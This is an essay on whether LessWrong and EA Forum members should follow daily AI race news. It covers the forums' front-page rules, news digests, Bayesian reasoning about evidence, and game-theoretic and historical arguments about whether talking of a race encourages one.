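# Whether AI safety communities should follow daily news of the AI race

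## The forums, the news and the question in dispute

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum are connected discussion websites where people who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence publish much of their thinking. The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete hard, and in late 2026 they released a new system between them every few days. Some forum members complain that news of this competition reaches their community late, or that hardly anyone there discusses it. Others think that following it daily makes people's judgement worse.

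Two short posts from 2025 give opposing advice. On 16 March, the LessWrong member utilistrutil argued in *Read More News* that people who work in AI safety should probably read somewhat more news. On 1 June, Isabel Dahlgren argued in *Consume less AI safety news* that people trying to form views on AI safety take in too much information and would think more clearly with less.

### Who runs the forums and who reads them

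LessWrong is the oldest of the three. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006, and in March 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, a new site for "refining the art of human rationality". Its regular users and the wider community around them are known as rationalists. The site became much less active after 2013, when Yudkowsky turned to fiction and Scott Alexander, another prominent contributor, left to write his own blog. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and has been called Lightcone Infrastructure since 2021.

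A site about reasoning came to have many posts about AI largely because of its founder, Yudkowsky. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and his essays drew readers who cared about both subjects.

By July 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given LessWrong and Lightcone over $2.3 million, the Future Fund had given them $2 million, and Open Philanthropy had given $760,000. The LessWrong team hopes that relying on donations weakens the temptation to chase clicks that most news publishers face. Moderators decide which posts appear on the front page, which visitors see by default, and each week they pick about three posts to send to a mailing list. In January 2025 that list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half opened the email.

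The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Every post there also appears automatically on LessWrong, so the two sites are nearly one for the purposes of this dispute. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is a separate site run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. It serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and act on them. Its members discuss global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Many people write for both LessWrong and the EA Forum, and *Read More News* appeared on both.

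Several newsletters connected to the forums are digests, regular summaries of recent news by someone who follows it closely. The best known in these circles is by Zvi Mowshowitz, usually called Zvi, who writes a long weekly post on AI that also appears on LessWrong. The site lists estimated reading times of 37 to 76 minutes for five issues from 2023 and 2024, which helps explain why utilistrutil recommends the newsletter but begs people to skim it. Another standard digest, Import AI, is by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. *Media channels*, a directory of AI safety outlets, describes it as weekly summaries of AI research. Transformer, by Shakeel Hashim, is a weekly briefing on AI and AI policy. It has thousands of readers in government, industry and public affairs, according to its blurb in Forethought's newsletter recommendations. The Center for AI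 Safety posts its own newsletter as a series on the EA Forum.

News also spreads through channels that leave little public trace. Dahlgren sketches a heavy consumer of AI safety material who follows the leading researchers on Twitter, listens to a podcast on the way to work, reads LessWrong in bed and has long discussions about AI governance in WhatsApp groups. Nobody outside those groups can count what passes through them. A news item that gets no post on LessWrong may still reach most of the site's regulars within hours.

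### What counts as AI race news

News, as utilistrutil defines it, is a report that makes public something that was not public before, such as an event, decision, deal or result. Many opinion columns, explainers, profiles and newsletters don't do this, even when a newspaper prints them, so they are commentary. AI race news is news about competition over AI between frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or between states.

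Five items show the range. Three come from the second half of November 2026, and the funding and security items are older.

- OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade site's roundup of the companies' own announcements.
- On an index of test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the lead at its highest setting, while one setting lower "everyone is tied at 62", as Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported.
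- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal training curves and asked AI companies to adopt one common measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for pacing development; the account comes from Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language report of about 24 November.
- In January 2025 the backers of Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI, presented their investment plans at a press conference.
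- In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist.

A single story can produce several news items in a week. On 24 February 2026 Axios reported that Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of War, had given Anthropic until that Friday to back down over safeguards on its AI. By the 26th the Pentagon had taken a first step towards blacklisting the company, and Anthropic's chief executive had published a statement on the talks. On Friday OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company shared Anthropic's red lines. By the weekend, a reader who had seen only the first report would have had an outdated picture of the dispute.

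Model releases alone now produce a steady stream of news. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race has sped up"), a 2026 article in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 from the four companies since January. That is one every three and a half days in those six weeks, compared with about one every nine days earlier in the year. The totals depend on what the newspaper counted as a major model, and several of the 44 are small, cheap versions of larger ones.

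Zvi's post on Astra mixes commentary with news. His verdict that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom is commentary, because OpenAI's release of Astra was already public and the verdict adds only his opinion of it. He also passes on news, including the Artificial Analysis scores and a quote from Altman conceding that there is more work to do on making the models pleasant to work with. Digests nearly always mix the two, so a reader who wants only the news has to pick it out.

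The forums define news more loosely. LessWrong's *News* tag covers posts "reflecting recent updates or announcements from the broader world", and members have used it for announcements of new models, Zvi's digests, an interview with an activist and a report on the year's Nobel prizes. A count of posts under that tag will therefore include a good deal of commentary and some news unrelated to the AI race.

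### Three questions that run together

People who argue about "following the news" on the forums are often answering different questions.

Whether the forums discuss AI race news less is a factual question, but it needs a comparison: less than the press does, less than AI researchers do on Twitter, or less than the subject's importance warrants. Counting posts and comments would go a fair way towards answering the first two versions. The third requires a judgement about how important the subject is, which counting can't provide.

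Whether an individual member should follow the news daily can vary from person to person. One commenter on the EA Forum suggested first considering how sensitive a person's work is to developments. Someone drafting a response to a government consultation on AI may have to rewrite it after a single announcement, while someone working on the mathematics of ideal reasoning could miss a month of releases without losing anything.

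One question is whether a community needs some members to follow the news for the rest. When the rules suddenly changed for H-1B visas, the permits on which many foreign engineers work in the United States, davekasten posted a short note on LessWrong, in *davekasten's shortform*, telling anyone affected to stop looking at LessWrong at once and read the latest news. He declined to summarise it because the reports conflicted and changed by the hour. His readers didn't need to have been watching immigration policy themselves, because someone who had been could tell them where to look.

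Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The forums might carry very little AI race news without harm if their members get it elsewhere. Each member might be right to ignore the daily news, while the group is still making a mistake because nobody follows it. And a community might be slow to hear news without each member needing to read more, since a single reliable digest could fix the delay.

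*Read More News* combines the question of whether individuals should follow the news with the question of whether the group should. It recommends skimming the headlines each day in Techmeme, a service that gathers the main technology stories into one email. One argument is that individuals who do this can adapt their plans sooner. Another is that when everyone keeps up, the group can start discussing subjects before they are out of date. The group might benefit even if the benefit to each individual is too small to notice.

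The two posts also contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In *Read More News*, utilistrutil is advising people who work in AI safety, and adds that some of them are news addicts who need to hear the opposite. Dahlgren, a master's student in mathematics at ETH Zurich who has done some machine-learning research, makes an exception for people working full-time on AI safety as researchers or policy-makers, which covers most of the people utilistrutil is advising. The two also mean different things by "news". Dahlgren complains about podcasts, videos, forum posts and group chats, which are mostly commentary, while utilistrutil mainly wants people to read headlines. A researcher could satisfy both by skimming Techmeme for five minutes each morning and dropping the podcasts.

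Much remains in dispute. Dahlgren argues that the field changes so fast that much of what people see is noise, and that hard problems need slow thought. If those reasons are good, it is difficult to see why they wouldn't also apply to people who work in the field. One commenter on the EA Forum called reading the news a waste of time even for people in AI policy. Dahlgren wrote in another post that June that she had given AI safety far more time than any other cause, and in the post on news she counts herself among the people who consume too much of it.

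### How a piece of news should change a belief

The claim that the news is "noise" and utilistrutil's belief that it keeps people in touch with reality are both claims about evidence. Both can be stated precisely using probability theory.

Start with a claim that might be true, and the probability that a person gives it before hearing anything new. That is the prior probability. When evidence arrives, the quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The resulting change in the person's probability is the update. Bayes' rule, the theorem that connects the three, is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4 (one chance for, four against):

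odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer will release its next flagship model before the end of the year. A newspaper then reports that the company has begun giving outside testers access to it. Suppose also that such a report would appear in 60% of cases where the model is released by then and in 20% of cases where it isn't, since companies also test models they later delay. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds of a release rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

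Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 situations like this one, 20 end in a release and 80 don't. The report appears in 12 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, or 28 in all. A release follows in 12 of those 28, which is 43%. The reader's probability has more than doubled from 20%, but a release by the end of the year is still less likely than not.

Noise, in these terms, is evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It may be accurate and exciting, but it would have appeared about as often if the claim were false, so it should barely change the reader's odds. One result in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2 comes close to an example. The new model scores 69.9% on a software-engineering test, against 62.3% for the company's earlier Opus 5.5. Developers choose which tests to publish, and almost any new flagship will beat its predecessor on some of them, so a flattering comparison is weak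 evidence about the size of the overall improvement. The same table shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on a different test, by 53.9% to 51.4%. A company has less reason to publish an unfavorable result unless it is true, so this is better evidence about how the two models compare on that kind of task.

The absence of a report can also be evidence. In the flagship model example, no report appears in 40% of the cases where a release is coming and in 80% of the cases where it isn't, a likelihood ratio of one half. A reader who follows the news and sees no report should therefore lower their probability of a release from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 11% (odds of 1 to 8). A reader who doesn't follow the news stays at 20% whether or not a report appears.

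## How much AI race news the forums carry and what their rules do with it

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI race news on LessWrong or the EA Forum. The complaint that members barely discuss the race, or hear about it late, rests on what individual members remember seeing. In *Stephen McAleese's shortform*, for example, McAleese recommended a critique of AI doom that the AI company Mechanize had published in November, and said he hadn't seen anyone share or discuss it on LessWrong yet. This is weak evidence, because even a regular reader can easily miss a post, and the critique was an opinion piece rather than news.

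Partial counts suggest that LessWrong has a lot of writing about AI, but that few of its most popular posts simply report an event.

### What people have counted

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, compared the site's six main subject tags in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022). In 2021 no tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the numbers for most other tags stayed level, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even larger among posts with higher scores.

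Raemon thought news was part of the cause. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 came out that spring, around the time Yudkowsky published two very pessimistic essays on AI. New training programmes for alignment researchers were also starting to produce people with things to write. On this account, news of the race did reach LessWrong in 2022, mostly through members' attempts to work out what it meant.

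More than half of LessWrong's 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025 are about AI, judging by their titles, but none of the titles announces a model launch, a funding round, a chip deal or a government decision. None of Zvi's weekly digests made the list. The posts closest to news are one on the "soul document" of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus (440 points) and a call for international red lines on AI signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state (338 points).

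The closest thing to a list of news is LessWrong's News tag, which in June 2026 held 35 posts dating back to October 2023. Three members wrote 25 of them. About 15 of the 35 report something a frontier developer or a government did in connection with the race, or about one every two months. Model releases alone were far more frequent than that, by Amar Ujala's count.

But members rarely use the tag, so the real rate must be higher. Zvi published 102 weekly digests from 19 October 2023 (issue 34) to 25 September 2025 (issue 135), and only five of them have the News tag. If members leave single news items untagged just as often, the site has carried about 20 times as many as appear under the tag, or roughly ten a month. That assumption is a guess, so the true figure could be well above or below ten.

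The tag is more useful for seeing which news gets discussed. The five tagged digests drew between 5 and 19 comments each, and issue 135, which LessWrong lists as a 44-minute read, drew two. A post on the new company founded by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, drew 35 comments, and one on OpenAI employees threatening to quit unless the board resigned drew 28. Members evidently will discuss a single dramatic event, but a digest covers so many stories that its comment thread has no obvious subject, and Zvi's readers can comment on his blog instead.

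More ordinary writing about the race often gets little attention. In late September 2025, a post on the state of frontier AI in China got 11 points and four comments. Another, which LessWrong lists under the title *Alibaba won the AI wars, we just don't see it yet*, got −10 points and no comments, though it may have been a bad post. These examples show that a site can carry writing about the race without much discussion, but two posts are too few to show that members dislike the subject.

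The tagged posts also bear on the complaint about lateness, because they show that members can post news within hours. One member posted Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic on the day Axios reported it, and three days later posted a comment Altman had made that day about red lines. Quotes from the Stargate press conference were on the site by the same evening, Washington time. Another LessWrong member wrote about a New York bill on frontier models on the day a legislator introduced it. These examples don't cover the items nobody posted, which are likely the ones people have in mind when they complain about lateness.

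There is more data on the EA Forum, but it doesn't show how much of the forum's content is news. Matt Brooks and his colleagues downloaded all its posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. They had language models summarise each month and grade about a quarter of the posts for qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence, but not for whether they reported recent events. The monthly summaries suggest that outside events drive a lot of the discussion. The summary for January 2025 links a change of mood to OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and the new US administration, and the one for February to sudden cuts in global health funding. A separate report by Google's Gemini includes the criticism that the forum's attention follows external shocks, such as the release of a new model. Brooks had asked for a portrait of the forum's collective spirit, partly as a game, so the report is weak evidence.

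The forums' coverage of race news could be measured. Brooks built a tool that charts how often any keyword appears on the EA Forum, and anyone can download a large set of dated LessWrong posts. Someone could list, say, 100 race events from a news archive and check how many got a post, how soon, and how many comments followed. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the forums carry a lot about AI but few stand-alone news reports, though how much race news they miss is unknown.

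### How LessWrong sorts a post

A new post on LessWrong starts as a personal blogpost and goes into a queue. A moderator usually looks at it within a few hours and either moves it to the front page or leaves it on the author's personal blog. Team member Ruby published the guide to this system on 31 May 2019, according to LessWrong's *Site Meta* page. The guide encourages members to write about practically anything without worrying whether it is on topic.

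The front page is more selective. A post there should be relevant to the site's main interests, be timeless, and try to explain something rather than persuade people to act. One moderator suggested judging timelessness by whether the author could explain why the question will still be relevant in a decade, when the media have moved on. The team makes some exceptions for its own announcements.

Suppose a member reports that OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. The post is relevant to a site about AI and explains rather than persuades, but it isn't timeless, because hardly anyone will need to know about that release in ten years. An essay on why a model can get better at tests without getting better judgement might pass, even if Astra was its only example. The rule therefore encourages authors to write commentary, or at least lasting lessons, instead of news.

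In *US AI Safety Institute will be 'gutted,' Axios reports*, Matrice Jacobine (2025) shared a press report about planned mass firings at the US government's AI safety body. The post stayed on the personal blog and got 11 points and one comment, "We are cooked", which other members voted down. A year later, the same member's link to Anthropic's statement on its talks with the Pentagon did much better, with 159 points and 22 comments.

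A first-time visitor to LessWrong sees no personal blogposts unless they turn them on with a control on the homepage. One member found the control only after a moderator mentioned it, and complained that it looked just like the buttons around it. If the moderators think the argument on a personal post is becoming too political or unproductive, they sometimes keep the post's comments out of the homepage's list of recent discussion, because they don't want the argument to be the first thing a newcomer reads.

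LessWrong members can adjust the mix of posts they see by adding points to every post with a given tag, subtracting points, or hiding the tag. Since January 2023 the default settings have favoured posts on rationality and on how the world works, to balance the large number of AI posts. Someone who wants all the news can get it from the site, but only by learning about these controls and changing them.

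The site moderates short posts, which it calls quick takes, more loosely and doesn't review each one. When several popular quick takes were political, promotional or about the community's internal affairs, a moderator wrote that these were fine and even good to post, but that the team still wanted to keep the front page timeless. Quick takes are therefore a suitable place for news, though the moderators have some reservations about it.

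### Why the moderators want a timeless front page

The team explained its reasons in guidelines for the new site's open beta, which predate the current guide. It wanted the front page to be both a place for people to learn to reason well and an archive of the community's knowledge. A post that interests people for only a couple of weeks adds little to either. The team also discouraged subjects that the public already discusses widely, because it is hard to say anything new about them. Big AI news usually has both problems, since it soon goes out of date and thousands of people are already discussing it.

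Politics was a further worry because political posts spread quickly, stir up emotion and can crowd out everything else, and a passing news story often sets them off. The guidelines included a sentence from Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", the origin of much of the community's wariness of politics. He argued that people treat political arguments like soldiers, defending every one on their own side and attacking every one on the other, and concluded that politics is an important place to apply good reasoning but a terrible place to learn it. He advised writers who need an example to teach a point about reasoning to choose one that won't set readers against each other, such as Louis XVI rather than a current president.

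Yudkowsky's essay is narrower than its reputation suggests. He was giving advice about teaching and choosing examples, not asking people to ignore politics. His advice also applies to only some AI race news. It covers a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but not a new score on a mathematics test, unless readers have become loyal to particular AI companies.

The moderators also had more practical aims. In *1 9 2018 update frontpage views* (2018), the team described personal blogs as a place for ideas that shouldn't be prominent for new users, including politics, community affairs and calls to action. *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction* contrasts the front page with the moderator's own Facebook wall, where interesting discussions alternate with angry tribal conflict, and argues that readers should have one place where they know they won't run into such conflict. *Renaming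 "Frontpage"* also aims to discourage discussions that are more stressful or time-wasting than they need to be. It concedes that the name makes the decision not to promote a good post seem too harsh.

These are decent reasons for keeping a stream of news off the front page. They don't show that members should avoid it, and the moderators don't claim they do. But the front page affects what members think their community cares about, and a newcomer who sees no news there may wrongly conclude that the community considers it unimportant.

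The moderators haven't always agreed on the rule. One wanted to keep political topics off the front page and admitted that he was in the minority. Two of his colleagues leaned towards allowing political posts as long as they were timeless. He replied that the team hadn't announced a change and should keep applying the old guidelines until it did. Either approach would keep a report on this week's chip controls off the front page, but an analysis of how governments behaved in past arms races could appear there under his colleagues' approach and might not under his.

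The hardest case was Zvi, who wrote regular posts during the Covid pandemic on the latest figures and government responses. The moderators put these posts on the front page even though, as one moderator said, they clearly broke the guidelines. Zvi toned down the more political passages after talking to the team. The moderator thought that rewriting the posts to fit the rules completely would have been about ten times as much work for him, and that enforcing rules too rigidly can stop a good writer from writing at all.

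A member objected that the rules now seemed to apply to everyone except "gold-star club members". He would have preferred a rule that allowed topics with political implications but kept out opinion pieces on American politics. He said a strict ban made little sense because AI safety is itself political. The moderator shared his discomfort and suggested making the button for personal posts easier to find, or showing a personal post to everybody once it had enough points. He also mentioned complaints from members who would have liked to read Zvi's Covid posts but hadn't known they existed.

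The LessWrong team, however, keeps Zvi's AI newsletters off the front page and labels them "Personal", so a first-time visitor doesn't see them. A moderator wrote that he still felt good about keeping them off the front page, but worried that the label pushed them too far out of sight. He said the site's categories were "straining a bit" as AI news heated up.

### The EA Forum and posts from X

The EA Forum has a similar rule. *The Frontpage/Community distinction* says most front page posts should be "relatively timeless", on topics that will still matter in five to ten years, and shouldn't say much about organisations, people or events within the effective altruism community. In 2022 the forum's staff changed the ranking for logged-out visitors so that a post about the community counts as if it had half its points. The staff explained that such posts tend to collect points and stay at the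 top because everyone can follow them and vote on them. Neither rule targets news about AI companies, but a story about a safety researcher changing jobs can easily fall under both.

After a member shared a post from X (formerly Twitter) about the safety researcher Jan Leike joining Anthropic, another member thanked him but worried about the forum filling up with such posts. He argued that people could get news from X and that the forum was worth visiting for its more careful thought. He would have preferred the same news with a few paragraphs on what it meant for people deciding which AI company to work for.

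The member who had shared the news agreed that a thoughtful analysis would be better, but said he wasn't qualified to write one. He took other members' votes for the bare news as a sign that it was relevant. He also said he often ended up on Twitter because important AI safety news wasn't on the forum. Someone else wished for a separate space for news, so that people didn't have to waste time on Twitter to stay up to date.

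The forum already had a topic for news, and users could set how much of it they saw, but one person in the discussion had searched for "News" without finding it. Others recommended two digests, one of them Transformer. A digest is probably better for most members, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to discuss a story with other members on the day it breaks.

Both sides had a point about how much work posting news should take. If every item must come with an analysis, someone qualified has to write it, and small but useful items may never appear. If bare links are welcome, the forum slowly becomes a smaller version of X. A short weekly news thread, separate from the main list, would largely avoid both problems.

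### The complaint about governance

The best-documented argument over what LessWrong neglects concerns policy. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post from spring 2025, criticises the site for barely discussing AI governance or outreach to the public and politicians. It argues that better governance might give technical alignment work more time, and that even well-aligned AI could gradually reduce people's influence over their own societies. As evidence that sceptics underrate outreach, it cites the campaign group Control AI, which cold-emailed members of the British Parliament, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk.

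One reply challenged the premise with a count. Its writer judged that 34% of the posts on a list of recent AI-tagged posts were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be. The complainant looked at the titles on the same list and found only 12% to 15%. Judging by the percentages, the list had a little over 30 posts, so each one moved the result by about three points. Since both people were counting the same posts, sampling error can't explain the gap. The reply's writer had included anything with a bearing on policy, while the complainant had included only posts directly about it.

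They disagreed, for instance, about a post by Zvi, whose analysis nearly always includes some policy. Anyone counting race news would face the same problem, because a digest with 40 stories could count as one news post, as 40, or as none if the counter treats it as commentary. The definition can easily change the answer threefold, as it did here.

Another commenter asked what "LessWrong" meant in the question. About half the site's users never write a post. The team that runs it had just helped publish AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and Yudkowsky, Alexander and Zvi already did plenty of outreach. He suggested that when a community doesn't do something, it's usually because nobody in it decided to. This is a good reply to blaming the community as a whole, but it doesn't explain why nobody decided to.

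The complainant then clarified that the question was about what ends up on the front page. A friend's answer had been that many of the most capable people had already moved into governance and outreach and had little to gain from posting on LessWrong. The other commenter mostly agreed. He thought AI 2027 had more effect as a website with a short address than it would have had as a forum post. A version was also posted on LessWrong, where it drew 676 points and 222 comments.

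Others blamed the forum's norms. One commenter argued that nobody wants to plan a political campaign in public on LessWrong, because the forum expects people to say what is true even when it does harm socially, while politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient facts. The complainant answered that honesty can work well in politics and gave Control AI's meetings as an example. Another commenter thought policy people would feel out of place on LessWrong and that a separate forum might suit them better. *Best practices already exist*, a later post, blames an "ugh-field around politics" among technical researchers, meaning that they flinch from the subject before thinking about it. Some members also stay quiet because they think talking about a race encourages one.

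Posts on policy can do well on the site. A few weeks after the complaint, a member described what her organisation had learned from briefing more than 70 British lawmakers on AI, and her post became one of the ten highest-scoring of the year, with 495 points. It fitted the front page criteria well, because its lessons will still be useful after those lawmakers have left office. So the site's members don't seem to object to politics as such, but they may prefer it in the form of general advice.

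### Who reads the news for whom

Most members don't need to read every announcement, because the digest writers do it for them. Besides Zvi's posts, LessWrong carries the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Suppose following the original sources takes ten hours a week and reading a digest takes 45 minutes. A hundred people who switch to the digest then save 925 hours a week between them, though its writer has to work a very long week. They also come to rely on that writer's judgement and pick up the writer's mistakes.

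Faster discussion happens on X and in private groups. X suits news better than a forum does, because a post there takes a minute to write and nobody expects it to be worth reading next year. Private groups are just as fast and let people talk with those they know. *Our current big stupid*, written by a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI, describes the group's server on Discord, a chat service, as highly active and full of alignment researchers, organisers and experienced protesters. A volunteer is not a neutral judge of how active the server is.

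LessWrong's short posts fill part of the gap. davekasten used them to tell members that the White House was asking for comments on its planned AI strategy, which was useful mainly to people who heard in time to reply. His warning about H-1B visas soon needed an addition, because the immigration agency had said that the new rule applied only to new applications. A short post is easy to update, whereas a front page essay would have gone into the archive with its main point already out of date.

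The timelessness rule can explain why a newcomer sees so little race news, and it probably discourages some people from posting any. It can't explain why members who have found the digests rarely comment on them. It also can't explain a recent fall in discussion, if there has been one, because the rule is much older than the current race. Dislike of politics might explain silence about the Pentagon or export controls, but it is unlikely to explain silence about test scores.

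Forum members may post little news because digests and group chats already keep them well informed. A short survey could test this by asking regular members of both forums, and a similar group of AI researchers who use X, whether they have heard of ten events from the past fortnight. If the forum members have heard of about as many, the lack of posts hasn't left them much less informed. If they have heard of far fewer, the digests are informing them less well than people assume.

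The moderators could also show news posts to everyone by default for a month. If comments on them rose sharply, that would mean low visibility was a large part of the problem. If they didn't, that would mean members either don't want to discuss the race on LessWrong or have already discussed it elsewhere.

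## The worry that talking about a race encourages one

Some forum members avoid posting race news because they worry the posts might encourage racing. They argue that describing AI development as a race makes developers and governments more confident that their rivals are racing. In their view, a developer that believes this hurries and cuts its safety work. They conclude that people who fear this result should not repeat the description, even when every fact in it is true.

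Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early statement of this worry. They treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger, citing corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They accepted that the story partly reflected real events, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But writing in November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, they thought researchers might still find a way of describing AI development that encouraged collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argued that the arms-race story gets AI's risks wrong and adds new ones.

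### Attention hazards and the older norm of discretion

A forum post about race news could still do harm even though the news is already public. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea or fact that people could already have found. For example, someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best. If all the experts start discussing defences against viruses, he can infer that viruses are worth looking into.

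Bostrom listed ways true information can cause harm but left open how common or serious each one is. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. For example, *Spycatcher*, a book he called rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The idea suited a community that already had a norm against speeding up AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) reported that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular rule among people worried about extinction from AI. Advertising a new capability can break that rule, because others are more likely to try something once they know it is possible. According to a post for Convergence Analysis, many effective altruists and rationalists know and refer to the concept of an information hazard.

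This kind of discretion has a precedent in nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933 and kept it secret for six years, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an EA Forum post on mistaken races. Grace mentions a later arrangement by Szilárd and his colleagues to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, and suggests that AI journals could do something similar by checking a result and recording who found it first without publishing the details.

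Szilárd's secret was very different from most race news because hardly anyone else had his idea in 1933, whereas OpenAI would learn of a Google model release without LessWrong. The norm makes good sense for a researcher who has found a cheaper way to train models, or who notices one in an obscure paper. It gives much less reason to keep quiet about a product launch.

### Whether AI development is an arms race at all

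Grace objects instead that race talk misdescribes the incentives. Her 2022 essay compares two games. In both, two players each decide whether to build, and building costs 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. The first number in each cell is your result and the second is your rival's.

| Arms race | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
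| **You hold off** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

In this game you should build whether or not your rival does, since −1 is better than −10 and 9 is better than 0. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both build and get −1, although you would both have preferred 0.

Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10.

| 50% chance of destruction | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
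|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **You hold off** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now each side does best by doing whatever its rival does. If both hold off, neither gains by changing course, so restraint can last.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of destruction. If that chance is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which is positive only when p is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10p, which beats holding off (−10) as long as p is below 90%. With these payoffs, any risk under 45% still leads to an arms race, and only a risk above 90% makes building a mistake whatever the rival does. The typical machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, well below 45%.

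But Grace made up the payoffs as an illustration, and she says that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Someone who accepts the researchers' estimate could therefore decide for or against building, depending on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat.

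Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). She agrees that people are racing to build AI, but denies that this proves racing is in their interest. Her example is chess champions who play each other fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The distinction matters to her because people use the supposed race to justify imposing huge risks on everyone else and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. She compares the developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

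In the 2022 essay, Grace reports her friends' reply that the rival may have worse values or take less care, so winning the race could be worth it even for a small chance of survival. She answers with a slightly richer model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, the rival ignores safety completely, and AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The other side's best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a safer winner is worth more than a chance of coming first. She has a low opinion of her models and claims only that they are better than the intuitions behind racing.

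Her case is weaker for the people who run AI companies than for countries. In Time in 2023 she conceded that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it may hardly matter to most of us. Elon Musk, who had long warned about AI, said in June 2025 that he joined in because AI was "happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, reproduces these remarks, in which he also said that he would like to be alive to see the result even if it was bad. Someone with those preferences may have good selfish reasons to race.

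### When belief in a race makes people hurry

Grace's second game also shows when race talk could do harm. In a true arms race, building is the better choice regardless of what you believe your rival will do, so talk makes no difference. In the 50% game, the better choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to build. If that probability is q, building is worth −1 − 5q to you and holding off is worth −10q, so building is better once q is above 20%. A run of excited articles that raised your estimate from 10% to 30% would change your decision, and your rival, seeing you build, would then have good reason to build too.

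*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a formal model of states competing over a risky technology, also makes the effect depend on how hostile and how capable the states are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will use the technology before it is safe only if it catches up. A highly hostile state that is already close behind will cut corners on safety to gain an advantage. On this model, calling AI a fight for survival is more worrying than reporting that one country is ahead, because it could make the states more hostile.

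Two cases from the last century suggest that belief in a race can make people hurry. In August 1939 Szilárd, who had kept the chain reaction secret, helped persuade President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme because he believed that Germany would get there first. Hitler decided against one in June 1942, but the Americans carried on, and in its peak year their project cost 0.4% of the country's GDP. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. In 1961 it had four, and the United States had about forty.

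*Are you really in a race?* estimates that these mistakes brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps ten years and the missile build-up by about five. Those figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The essay also mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American prediction that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb.

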